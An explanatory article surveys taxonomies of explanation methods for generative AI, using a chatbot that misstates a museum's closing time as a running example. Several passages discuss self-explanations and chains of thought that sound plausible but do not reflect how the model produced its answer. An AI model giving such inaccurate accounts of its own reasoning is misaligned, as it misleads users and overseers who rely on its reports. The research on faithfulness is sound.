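# How explanation methods for generative AI are classified, and how training data and prompts are used to explain outputs

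## What is there to explain when a model generates text or images?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, usually a written one. An explanation method gives an account of why a model produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does. The field that develops these methods, explainable AI, is older than today's generative models and grew up mostly around classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) proposes a taxonomy of explanation methods and lists reasons why people want explanations of generated content too. Users have to catch errors in text that reads fluently whether or not it is true, and they want to know how to change a request that went wrong. In a legal dispute, someone may have to establish whether a harmful output originated with the model's developer,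 a supplier of data or the user.

### How a model produces its output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, which uses a vocabulary of only four words, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. A prompt is the text the model has to continue. In a chatbot, it usually includes instructions from the company as well as the user's message.

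The software could always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt would then yield the same answer every time, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the text is generic and repetitive. Most systems instead sample the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95.

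A neural network computes the probabilities through a long calculation that depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training sets their values, and its first phase is called pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compares the prediction with the actual next token. The loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "all" was correct in the example above, the loss is about 0.82. If the correct word was "that", to which the model gave a low probability, the loss is about 2.53. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise or fall if only that parameter changed slightly. The training program moves every parameter a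 small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of text.

Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller and more selective data. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good responses, followed by preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where a person or another model has preferred one to the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published all the training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so outsiders can compare the sizes of the training phases, which is usually impossible. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for an intermediate phase, and 45 billion for everything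 after that. Those 45 billion are less than 1 per cent of the total.

After training, a model's parameters are fixed, and a prompt changes only the input to the calculation. A document can therefore affect a chatbot's answer either through the training data, where it helped adjust the parameters, or through the prompt. The second route is easy to see, but a training document leaves no separate record in the model, only its share of a very long series of small adjustments.

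Many image generators are instead diffusion models. To train one, the developer repeatedly adds a little random noise to real images until only noise remains, and trains a network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by an encoded version of the user's text. Some diffusion models for text start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that these models have no fixed left-to-right order and so no "next token" to explain. One can instead ask at which step the model settled on a given word.

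### One wrong answer, several questions

Suppose a visitor pastes a museum's notice into a chatbot and asks for a short summary. The notice gives the closing time as five, but the summary gives it as six. The visitor wants to know why.

The cause may lie in the prompt. The notice may also mention a café that stays open until six, or the visitor's message may have hinted at a late visit. Anyone could delete the café line and run the chatbot again to see whether six still appears in the answer. The question is the same whether the visitor pasted the notice or the software fetched it automatically, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

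The explanation may also lie in the training data. If the data contained thousands of pages about museums that close at six, or an old page from before this museum changed its hours, those pages may have raised the probability of "six" after the words "The museum closes at". A direct test would be to retrain the model without those pages and compare the two models. But with trillions of tokens of training data, it isn't feasible to do this for one document after another.

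An engineer who asks "why six?" might instead be looking for the parts of the network that carried the "five" forward from the notice and whatever outweighed them.

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) treat all of these as versions of one problem they call attribution, which is dividing responsibility for an output among the pieces of the input, the training examples or the components of the model. Separate research communities have worked on each version with little contact, although their methods are much the same. They remove or alter something and measure the effect, use gradients to estimate the effect, or fit a simple linear model that imitates the complicated one. The communities therefore have good reason to read each other's papers, but their results are not interchangeable, because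 a score for a line in the notice doesn't measure the influence of any web page in the training data.

The visitor will probably try none of this and just ask the chatbot why it wrote six. Suppose it replies that the notice gives six as the closing time in summer. The chatbot generates this self-explanation token by token, as it did the summary, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how it produced the earlier "six". The same doubt applies to a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer.

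Several of these explanations can be true at once. The café line may have mattered only because training had already made six a likely closing time for a museum. But the explanations suggest different fixes. A visitor can reword a prompt or delete a confusing line, while only someone who can retrain or edit the model can change what it learned from the web.

### Why methods for classifiers do not carry over directly

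A classifier that reads the same notice and returns either "open after five" or "closed by five" has one output with one score, and an explanation method can measure how much each word of the notice moved that score. Schneider points out that a yes-or-no decision contains a single bit of information and a choice among a few million categories contains a few dozen bits at most, while a generated text or image contains thousands or millions. The museum summary involves many choices besides the hour, such as mentioning the closing time at all, leaving out the ticket prices, and using a cheerful tone. Nobody wants all of these explained, so somebody has to decide which ones the explanation should cover.

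*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes text generation as repeated classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows as the text does. This is correct, so any explanation method for classifiers can be run on a single step, but the result is hard to interpret. When the model generates "six", its input includes both the prompt and its own earlier output, "The museum closes at". An hour nearly always follows those words, so they are excellent predictors, but they don't help explain why the hour is six when the hour in the notice is five.

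Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading a score on the model's own earlier words as a finding about the prompt. His illustration is close to the museum case. A practitioner investigates an invented fact in a summary, finds most of the score on the words just before it, and concludes that the source document played no part. The scores do not support that conclusion. To measure the document's influence, the practitioner has to hold the generated words fixed and score only the document's words. Nguyen tested how much this matters in practice with 120 factual questions and a small open model. When every word in the input could receive a score, the model's own words took 29 per cent of the total and the question took only 25 per cent. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. In a summary of several paragraphs, the model's own words make up far more of the input,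 so the problem probably persists there.

Chance also affects the output. Suppose the model gave "five" a probability of 0.90 and "six" 0.07, and "six" happened to be drawn. If the visitor runs the prompt again, the correct hour will probably appear. What needs explaining in that case is why "six" had a 7 per cent probability, since the draw itself was random. Once the prompt and the earlier tokens are fixed, the model calculates the probabilities for the next token without any randomness, so one can ask what raised or lowered the figure for "six". *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of 63 articles, therefore seems to go too far when it infers that explaining a generative model cannot mean justifying a single output and has to mean accounting for the process that shapes the whole range of possible outputs. The review's warning that methods borrowed from classifiers often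 give unstable explanations is better supported, because a second run of the same prompt may produce a different text, with different things in it to explain.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Here, an explanation gives a person understandable reasons why a model produced its output. Two qualities of a good explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, are easy to confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

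The chatbot's remark about summer hours is plausible if the notice has a line about summer. But if we delete that line, generate the summary a few hundred times, and "six" turns up as often as before, the line was probably not the cause, and the explanation was plausible without being faithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Suppose a chart scores every token in the notice and gives the highest scores to a comma and the word "Thursday". Most readers would assume the chart was broken, but if changing those two tokens reliably turns the six back into a five, they do affect the model's output.

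According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility,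 meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as a separate quality.

The gap is most worrying for self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has overemphasised plausible explanations at the expense of faithful ones, and suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithfulness. That suggestion is a conjecture, though a natural one, because raters can reward an explanation for sounding right but cannot see whether it is true of the model.

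Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's calculation, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two don't match. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and to establish for which models, tasks or inputs it is faithful enough to use.

"Faithful" also has a second meaning. Researchers who study invented content often call an output unfaithful when it departs from the source text, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many people confuse the two meanings. The museum summary is unfaithful to the notice in this second sense, but the visitor was asking why it gave the wrong hour, and an explanation of that can still be faithful.

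How well someone can test an explanation depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights, its gradients and often its training data, while black-box access covers only prompts and outputs. The visitor has black-box access, as do most outside researchers who study the leading commercial models. According to Schneider, this rules out many explanation methods. The visitor can still delete the café line and try again. They could search the training data for the old web page only if the developer had published that data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

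## How do researchers classify explanation methods for generative models?

Researchers were classifying explanation methods before ChatGPT appeared. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and found most existing taxonomies shallow, limited to a sub-field, or useful mainly for dividing a survey into chapters. Researchers have since proposed new schemes for generative models. Schneider's is a good place to start because it covers both text and images and separates several questions that other schemes merge.

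### How Schneider built his taxonomy

Schneider wrote a narrative review, meaning he selected and interpreted papers instead of counting every paper that met fixed criteria. Between 15 February and 15 March 2024, he searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "explainability large language models" and "explainability diffusion model". He then checked the references of the papers he found and looked for later papers that cited them. He preferred peer-reviewed work but often included preprints he judged good enough, and he was stricter with older papers than with new ones.

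To build his taxonomy, Schneider used a procedure that Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann proposed for information systems research in 2013. He alternated between general concepts, mostly from earlier surveys, and individual papers on explaining generative models, revising his dimensions as he went. Another researcher could follow the same procedure and arrive at different dimensions. Schneider describes the result as a snapshot, though he expects the dimensions to last with some changes.

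### The dimensions

Schneider's first group of dimensions describes the explanation that a method produces. Scope is how much the explanation covers, and he divides it into three kinds. Input scope is familiar from work on classifiers. A local explanation deals with one input, such as the museum notice, and a global explanation deals with the model's behaviour in general. Output scope matters because generated outputs are long. A focused explanation covers one attribute, such as the closing time or the cheerful tone, and a holistic explanation covers all of them. Interaction scope is whether the explanation covers a single exchange or a whole conversation. An explanation of a whole conversation might include why the user gave up halfway.

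Schneider found no technique that explicitly explains whole interactions. The closest case he gives is a study of price negotiations between people and a language model, in which some people asked the model for its decision criteria and used the answers to get a better deal. The researchers found this by reading the negotiations, without using an algorithm. An empty category can still be useful in a taxonomy because it can show researchers where work is missing.

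Modality is the form of the explanation, such as text, images or numbers. Most explanations have only one, although Park and colleagues found in 2018 that written and visual justifications each improved when a system produced both. Schneider uses the term "dynamics" for two largely unrelated properties. One is whether the user can ask for more or steer the explanation. The other is whether what the explanation covers changes from case to case. A map of pixel scores is static because it assigns a number to every pixel of every picture. A written explanation can be dynamic, covering different kinds of object and cause for different pictures. For one picture, it might be that a moving red car makes the scene more vivid, and for another, that a snowy landscape fits the word "bright" in the prompt.

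The second group of dimensions concerns what a method needs and how it works. The most important is the foundational source, which can be the model, its optimization (the training process), its training data or the prompt. Methods also differ in how much access they require, from black-box to white-box, with a wide range of "grey-box" arrangements in between. Another dimension separates self-explanations from explanations produced by a different model or algorithm. For example, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to.

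Unlike the other dimensions, sample difficulty doesn't sort methods, because it is a property of the case and the same method can handle both easy and hard cases. Schneider includes it because Saha and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3's explanations of data labels deteriorated much more on hard examples than human explanations did. This finding is a useful warning to anyone who tests a method only on easy cases. Schneider notes that current explanation algorithms do the same amount of computation for easy and hard cases.

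### Two meanings of "training data" and "prompt"

Schneider describes the four sources in one passage as what methods draw on to generate explanations, and in another as things people can modify to make a model easier to explain. The two descriptions are quite different for training data.

A researcher might trace the closing time of six in the museum summary to an old web page in the training data and cite that page as a cause of the output. Training data can also give a model the ability to write explanations. A model learns to write "because" from texts in which people give reasons. Schneider imagines removing every such text, along with words like "because" and "due to", from the training data. The model would never generate those words, and a request for step-by-step reasoning would fail. In a milder version, a developer trains a model on correct results with bad explanations, and the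 model performs its tasks well but explains them poorly.

Schneider mentions two more effects of this second kind. Programming code in the training data can improve some forms of reasoning. Specialising a model in one domain leaves fewer possible explanations to choose from, which makes errors less likely and checking easier. Knowing about effects of this kind doesn't let a developer trace an output to a document. For example, a developer who adds thousands of worked explanations to the training data may get a model that explains its answers fluently, but still not know which web page the "six" came from.

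The two meanings also need different tests. Retraining a model without a web page shows whether that page caused an output. To check whether texts that give reasons gave a model its ability to explain, researchers would train models with and without such texts and compare their explanations. A good result on one test is not evidence of a good result on the other.

The term "prompt" similarly covers two uses. A prompt can elicit an explanation, as when a user asks a chatbot to reason step by step before it answers. It can also restrict the model to given facts, as when software fetches a document and adds an instruction to answer only from it. Schneider counts this restriction as support for explanation because the reader can verify the answer against one short document instead of trillions of tokens of training data. But the restriction doesn't itself explain the answer, and the model may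 not follow it. The museum's notice was in the prompt and gave the hour as five, but the summary still gave it as six.

A prompt can also be the thing under investigation, a role that Schneider's scheme handles awkwardly. For example, the visitor deletes the line about the café and runs the chatbot again to find out what that line did. Schneider assigns such methods mainly to the model because they use it to generate the explanation. He also links them partly to the prompt, but his reason is that one could prompt a language model to produce the scores itself. "Prompt-based explanation" can therefore mean a request for reasons, a restriction to certain documents, or a measurement of what each line in the prompt contributed.

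### Four families of technique

For the techniques themselves, Schneider uses four families that were already common in the literature.

Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or pixel, for its relevance to the output. Some techniques remove or change parts of the input, and others use gradients. Surrogate techniques fit a much simpler model that imitates the large one, and decomposition techniques divide the output's score among the network's layers and finally among the input words. Schneider also includes techniques based on attention weights, the numbers that control how much one token draws on another. Researchers have not settled whether those weights show which words mattered.

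Sample-based techniques work with whole examples. Schneider includes training-data attribution, adversarial samples and counterfactual explanations in this group. An adversarial sample is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to alter the output. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would produce a specified alternative output, and people may well notice that change.

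Probing shows what information a model has captured. Usually a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, on the network's activations, which are the intermediate values in its calculation. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the activations, then the activations contain information about parts of speech. In one study that Schneider cites, researchers probed the language model RoBERTa at different points in its training and found that it learned information about parts of speech before long-distance information such as topics. Schneider also groups work on individual neurons with probing.

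Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network into steps a person can follow. Circuit analysis is the best-known example. A researcher picks a behaviour, builds a dataset that reproduces it, and chooses a measure of the model's performance. The researcher then decides which units to examine, such as layers, and runs experiments to remove the connections that make no difference. What remains is the circuit for that behaviour.

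Schneider maps the four families to sources and to the access they require. He also selects two techniques outside them, chain of thought and retrieval-augmented generation.

| Family or technique | Main source | Partial source | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Model | Prompt | White-box; black-box gives limited results |
| Sample-based | Training data, model | None | White-box |
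| Mechanistic interpretability | Model | Training data | White-box |
| Probing | Model, optimization, prompt | None | White-box |
| Chain of thought | Prompt | Training data | Black-box, as a form of self-explanation |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Prompt | Training data | Not classified |

The training data column combines two meanings of the term. Training data is a main source for sample-based techniques because they cite training examples. It is a partial source for chain of thought because a model cannot write reasons if its training data contained none. For retrieval-augmented generation, the meaning of "data" is broader. Schneider notes that the data can be extrinsic, and the retrieved documents may never have been in the training set.

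Some other entries in the table describe the typical methods in a family but not all of them. A counterfactual explanation needs no training data and often no white-box access. The museum visitor, for example, could search for the smallest change to the notice that turns "six" into "five". Schneider's account of probing includes datasets that test a model on particular points of grammar, and anyone who can send prompts and read the answers can run these tests.

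### Five other schemes

In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) first group explanation methods by how people adapt the model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, a developer takes a pretrained model, typically with up to a billion parameters, and trains it further on labelled examples of one task, such as recognising whether a review is positive. In the prompting paradigm, the user of a larger model describes the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. Zhao and colleagues then separate base models, which have only been pretrained, from assistant models such as ChatGPT, which developers have also trained to follow instructions.

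The division makes sense because people ask different questions about each kind of model. For a fine-tuned model, they ask what it learned about language in pretraining and how fine-tuning equipped it for the task. For a base model, they ask how it uses what it learned in pretraining when it responds to a prompt, and for an assistant, how it learned to hold an open-ended conversation. Within the fine-tuning paradigm, Zhao and colleagues separate local from global explanations and divide the local ones into feature attribution, attention-based explanation, example-based explanation and explanation in natural language. Schneider treats attention-based explanation as a kind of feature attribution rather than a separate class.

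*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by the architecture of the model they explain. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text in both directions and are good at comprehension tasks. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, generate text from left to right. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, use an encoder to read the input and a decoder to generate the output, and suit tasks like translation. The paper lists 24 methods, eight for each architecture, and records whether each method is local or global and whether its explanation comes at "prompt time" or post hoc.

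Some methods depend on the model's architecture. Progressive Inference, a method for decoder-only models that classify texts, works because these models process text from left to right. The intermediate prediction at any word depends only on the words up to that point, so one run shows how the prediction changes with each word, with almost no extra computation. Other methods seem to be grouped by architecture for historical reasons. Palikhe and colleagues put self-explanation under encoder-decoder models because WT5, an early system that learned to give reasons with its answers, had that architecture, although people now mostly read self-explanations from decoder-only chatbots. Feature attribution is a general technique and appears under all three architectures.

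Zhang and colleagues use their unified view of attribution to arrange methods in a grid, by what receives a score (input features, training examples or model components) and by the technique that computes it (perturbation, gradients or linear approximation). They use the empty cells to suggest new research. For example, methods for input features and training examples already use second-order gradients, which measure how the gradient itself changes. They found no such method for model components and propose exploring one.

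Han and colleagues found in 2022 that eight feature-attribution methods all fit a simple model to the complicated one near a particular input. The methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. This helps explain why two respectable methods can give different scores for the same output, since they approximate the model over different sets of inputs. That something similar holds for attribution to training examples and model components is a hypothesis.

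Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their grid does not cover every method. Some methods fit nonlinear surrogates, some estimate the value of training examples by simulation or reinforcement learning, and some find components with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. They also answer a more basic objection, that the three research communities have done well separately and should stay separate. Someone estimating the value of training examples may learn more from work on choosing small training sets than from work on highlighting words. Zhang and colleagues accept that separate fields make such comparisons easier, but argue that researchers can still use ideas from the other fields.

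The January 2026 review *Explainable Generative AI*, by Kumarage and Saarela of the University of Jyväskylä, opens with three things an explanation can be about. The first is the output, such as why a particular word or object appears in it. The second is the model's latent space, the internal representation from which it generates. The third is sources, meaning training data and retrieved documents. This division would suit most of the methods discussed so far, but the review does not use it to sort its 63 studies. Eighteen of those are themselves reviews. The techniques in the other 45 are sorted by novelty, as pre-existing, modified or novel, and then by mechanism, timing, scope, audience and whether they are quantitative or qualitative.

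*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a large survey of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. It groups explanation methods by whether they deal with the raw features of the input, the knowledge inside the model, or the role of samples. Samples include both training examples and the examples that a user puts in a prompt to demonstrate a task.

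### The same four methods in every scheme

Four well-known methods make the schemes easier to compare: influence functions, chain of thought, Integrated Gradients and circuit analysis. An influence function estimates how an output would change if a training example had more or less weight. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores parts of the input. It starts from a neutral baseline, such as an input with blanks in place of words, and moves in small steps towards the actual input, adding up the gradients for each word along the way.

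| Scheme | Influence functions | Chain of thought | Integrated Gradients | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Sample-based | Separate technique, outside the four families | Feature attribution; also probing, when it scores neurons | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Zhao and colleagues | Local, when they explain one prediction | Prompting paradigm | Fine-tuning paradigm: local, gradient-based feature attribution | Global, when it describes the model in general |
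| Palikhe and colleagues | No class | Decoder-only, prompt time | Feature attribution, which recurs under all three architectures | Decoder-only, post hoc |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training examples, gradients | No place | Input features, gradients | Components, perturbation (with gradient-based shortcuts) |
| *Explainable Generative AI* | Not listed | Both pre-existing and modified | Both pre-existing and modified | Not listed |
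| Yang and colleagues | Samples | No heading of its own | Raw features | Knowledge inside the model |

The schemes differ least on Integrated Gradients, which fits under feature attribution in every scheme that has such a class. Variants of the method complicate the classification. Researchers have used the same calculation to score neurons instead of words, so it also appears in Schneider's section on probing.

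Chain of thought is the hardest method to classify because researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation method. Zhang and colleagues have no category for it because it does not assign a score to anything. Palikhe and colleagues give it a class because they think it offers insight into the model's reasoning. Schneider treats it as a way to elicit explanations, and warns that these are unreliable as accounts of the model's inner workings but may still help a user check an answer. Each classification therefore depends on an assumption about whether a chain of thought explains anything.

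Influence functions are missing from two of the schemes, for different reasons. Palikhe and colleagues' scheme has no class, under any architecture, for methods that score training examples. The Jyväskylä review searched six databases for papers that mentioned both explainable AI and generative AI, or an abbreviation of either, in the title, abstract or keywords, and it excluded preprints. Researchers who work on influence functions or circuits usually use other terms and publish many of their results as preprints. The review acknowledges that its search may have missed related work under other names, so a method's absence from it isn't evidence that researchers don't use the method on generative models. The search terms also brought in some papers on a different subject, such as Bird and Lotfi's, which explains a classifier that distinguishes AI-generated images from real ones.

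The schemes also differ in where they separate prompts from data. Suppose a user pastes in three good summaries of other museums' notices before asking for a fourth. Yang and colleagues count these three summaries as samples, in the same group as training examples. Zhang and colleagues would treat their words as input features, and Schneider would assign them to the prompt. Palikhe and colleagues have a separate class for methods that study such examples. All of these choices are defensible, but there is good reason to group the summaries with the prompt when the aim is to decide what to do about a bad output. The summaries do teach the model something, as training examples do, but the user can easily delete them and they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

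### Are the categories exclusive?

The categories of explanation methods are not clear-cut, and several of the researchers who devised them say so. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an influential survey that predates today's chatbots, observed that many methods fit into different branches of a taxonomy depending on how one looks at them. It supported this by comparing its own scheme with an earlier one. Some methods that the survey had put in two categories, because they applied to different kinds of network, fell into a single category in the earlier scheme. In other cases, one of the survey's categories corresponded to two in the earlier scheme.

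LIME is a standard example of a method that belongs to two categories. It removes words from the input in many random combinations, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its score. Zhang and colleagues list LIME under linear approximation, but point out that it is also a perturbation method, because it has to perturb the input to get the data it fits. The same is true of Datamodels and TRAK, two methods for training examples that they also list under linear approximation.

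Schneider writes more generally that the most common ways of structuring explanation techniques are "unfortunately, not conceptually clean". His example is the distinction between feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability. "Feature attribution" describes the form of the explanation, a set of relevance scores, while "mechanistic" describes what the researcher investigates (neurons and their connections) and how (by reverse engineering). Because the labels describe different aspects of the work, both can apply to the same study. For example, a researcher could trace a word's effect through the network's components and report the result as a score for that word.

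Schneider still uses the familiar families because readers know the names and find them easy to understand. A cleaner scheme with unfamiliar names would make the literature harder to find, since someone who wants to learn about circuits needs to know that researchers call the field mechanistic interpretability. He keeps the old families as labels and also describes each one using his dimensions, such as scope and access. Overlap between dimensions is not a problem, because a method can have a value for each. But a method can also have several values within one dimension. Probing, for example, draws on three of the four foundational sources, so knowing that a technique draws on the model or the prompt does little to identify it.

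Classifying explanation methods by mathematical definitions still requires judgement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies feature-attribution methods by the formal properties they satisfy. Several of the methods exist in multiple variants, and whether a method has a property can depend on which variant and implementation one takes as standard. The paper records these dependencies. According to the paper, borderline cases remain, and a property observed on images may not carry over to text.

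*Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) argues that existing taxonomies lack a solid motivation and rest mainly on subjective preferences, and it offers one based on a mathematical framework instead. It distinguishes, among other things, between intrinsic methods, which develop the model's parameters and its explanations together, and post-hoc methods, which extract explanations from a model that is already trained. A formal definition can make this distinction precise, but a reader may still need a different one, such as between local and global explanations or between text and images. Some of the subjectivity is harmless, because the choice depends on what the reader wants to do.

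The criticism is more serious when an author presents a choice made for convenience as a finding. If Palikhe and colleagues list self-explanation only under encoder-decoder models, a newcomer may wrongly conclude that the method does not suit other models.

### Do the schemes help anyone choose a method?

The main practical reason to have a taxonomy is to help people choose a method. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) argues that researchers should map methods to explanation problems, because people use AI in very different settings and need different things from an explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel want practitioners to use a taxonomy as a list of possible requirements. Before looking at particular methods, a practitioner would decide whether the method has to work without access to the model's internals, whether it should explain one output or the whole model, and how much information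 the recipient can absorb.

Schneider's dimensions work fairly well for the museum visitor, who has only prompts and outputs, wants to understand one answer, and cares about one attribute of it. Required access alone rules out most of the methods in the table. It leaves self-explanation and the simple form of feature attribution in which the visitor deletes part of the prompt and tries again. Schneider adds that deletion usually gives coarser and less accurate results when one sees only the output text and not its probability, which suggests running each version of the prompt many times.

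The grid of Zhang and colleagues is more useful to a developer. Suppose a publisher complains that the chatbot reproduces its articles, and the developer wants to know which training documents were responsible. The developer can use the grid to find methods that score training examples, then choose among them largely by how much computation they require. Retraining without a document is the most direct test, but it takes a new training run for every document. The Shapley value divides credit more fairly by averaging a document's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data. With n documents there are 2ⁿ subsets, so even 20 documents would require about a million training runs. Gradient methods avoid retraining but give only an approximation.

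The taxonomy by Palikhe and colleagues gives little guidance on choosing a method for generative models, although they claim it offers practical guidance for selecting methods suited to different model families. Encoder-only models like BERT are not designed to write free text, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 are both decoder-only, so most people with a question about a chatbot start in the decoder-only branch. That branch includes feature attribution, studies of examples in the prompt, chain of thought and mechanistic interpretability. These methods are used to answer very different questions, and knowing a model's architecture does not help in choosing among them. The scheme of Zhao and colleagues has a similar limit, since almost every chatbot user is in the prompting paradigm.

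The Jyväskylä review sorts techniques by novelty, which is of little use to practitioners because a new technique may be better or worse than an old one. Its grouping by audience is more promising. The review matches studies to developers, end users, domain experts, educators and regulators, and finds that most serve developers and end users. But this grouping reflects only the audience the researchers had in mind. The review cites 13 studies that did not evaluate their techniques, and many of the others measured the model's performance rather than the quality of the explanation.

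The largest gap in these classifications, for a practitioner choosing a method, is that none has a category for faithfulness, which matters most to that choice. Palikhe and colleagues discuss how to measure faithfulness, but in a separate section after their classification. Schneider deliberately left the evaluation of explanations out of his survey. A single rating for each family would probably mislead, since faithfulness varies with the model and the task. But without any rating, readers could misread Schneider's access table, which gives self-explanation a full mark for black-box use and feature attribution only a partial one. The marks correctly show availability, but a visitor who took them for a recommendation would ask the chatbot why it wrote "six" and not try deleting the café line. Of the two, deleting the line is the one that tests how the notice affected the answer.

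## At what stage is an explanation obtained?

Ante-hoc methods prepare for explanation before or during training, while post-hoc methods start from a trained model. If the museum visitor deletes the café line from the notice and runs the chatbot again, that test is post-hoc, because nobody had to build the chatbot with it in mind. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods and found that this distinction, usually called "stage", was one of the few they had in common. However, researchers have used the word "stage" for several different things.

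### From two stages to a whole workflow

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles, more than 200 of which proposed new methods. They found two main criteria for distinguishing the methods, scope and stage, and define stage as the point at which a method generates explanations. They describe ante-hoc methods as those in which the developer considers explainability from the beginning and during training, so that the finished model is naturally explainable. This description doesn't quite fit their definition of stage.

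A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, shows the difference between preparing for an explanation and obtaining one. Before training, a bank might choose a small tree because people can follow it. But the bank can obtain an explanation for refusing a particular applicant only after that person applies and someone traces the application's path through the tree.

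Other schemes add a stage before the model is built. Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019) divides the field into pre-modelling explainability, which concerns the dataset, explainable modelling, and post-modelling explainability, where most researchers work. *Explainable artificial intelligence* (Minh et al., 2022) uses nearly the same division, with "interpretable model" in the middle. A description of the training data would count as pre-modelling. The museum visitor could learn from it that the chatbot was trained on old web pages, but not whether one of those pages led to the "six". The middle category is a type of model rather than a stage, so these schemes have the same ambiguity as the two-part version.

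In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) criticize how researchers use these terms. They find that researchers use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but apply "ante-hoc" to transparent models, models whose form respects the constraints of a particular domain, and systems in which one model produces both the prediction and the explanation. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A linear model with few terms is transparent, but if its inputs are the output of a neural network, nobody can say what the terms mean. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also transparent but just as hard to read. Speith likewise notes that such a model may need post-hoc methods to become understandable again.

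Sokol and Vogt argue that the main difference between explanations is where their information comes from, not when they are generated. A rule extracted from a large decision tree is obtained after training, but it is truthful because it comes directly from the tree. An explanation from a surrogate model comes from a separate model and may be wrong about the original. The source of an explanation's information is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the stage at which it is obtained. Sokol and Vogt also insist that truthfulness is not enough, because an explanation that an engineer can follow may mean nothing to a patient.

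Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose many more stages in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. They want explanations of six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel that communicates the results. They say most existing work deals only with the output. They also collect 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask, and suggest that an AI agent could explain the answers in terms each group understands. For the museum chatbot, their scheme would add questions such as how often it gets opening hours wrong. The answer would be useful but wouldn't explain this particular error. The proposal best suits an organisation that runs the whole workflow itself, rather than the visitor, who sees almost none of it.

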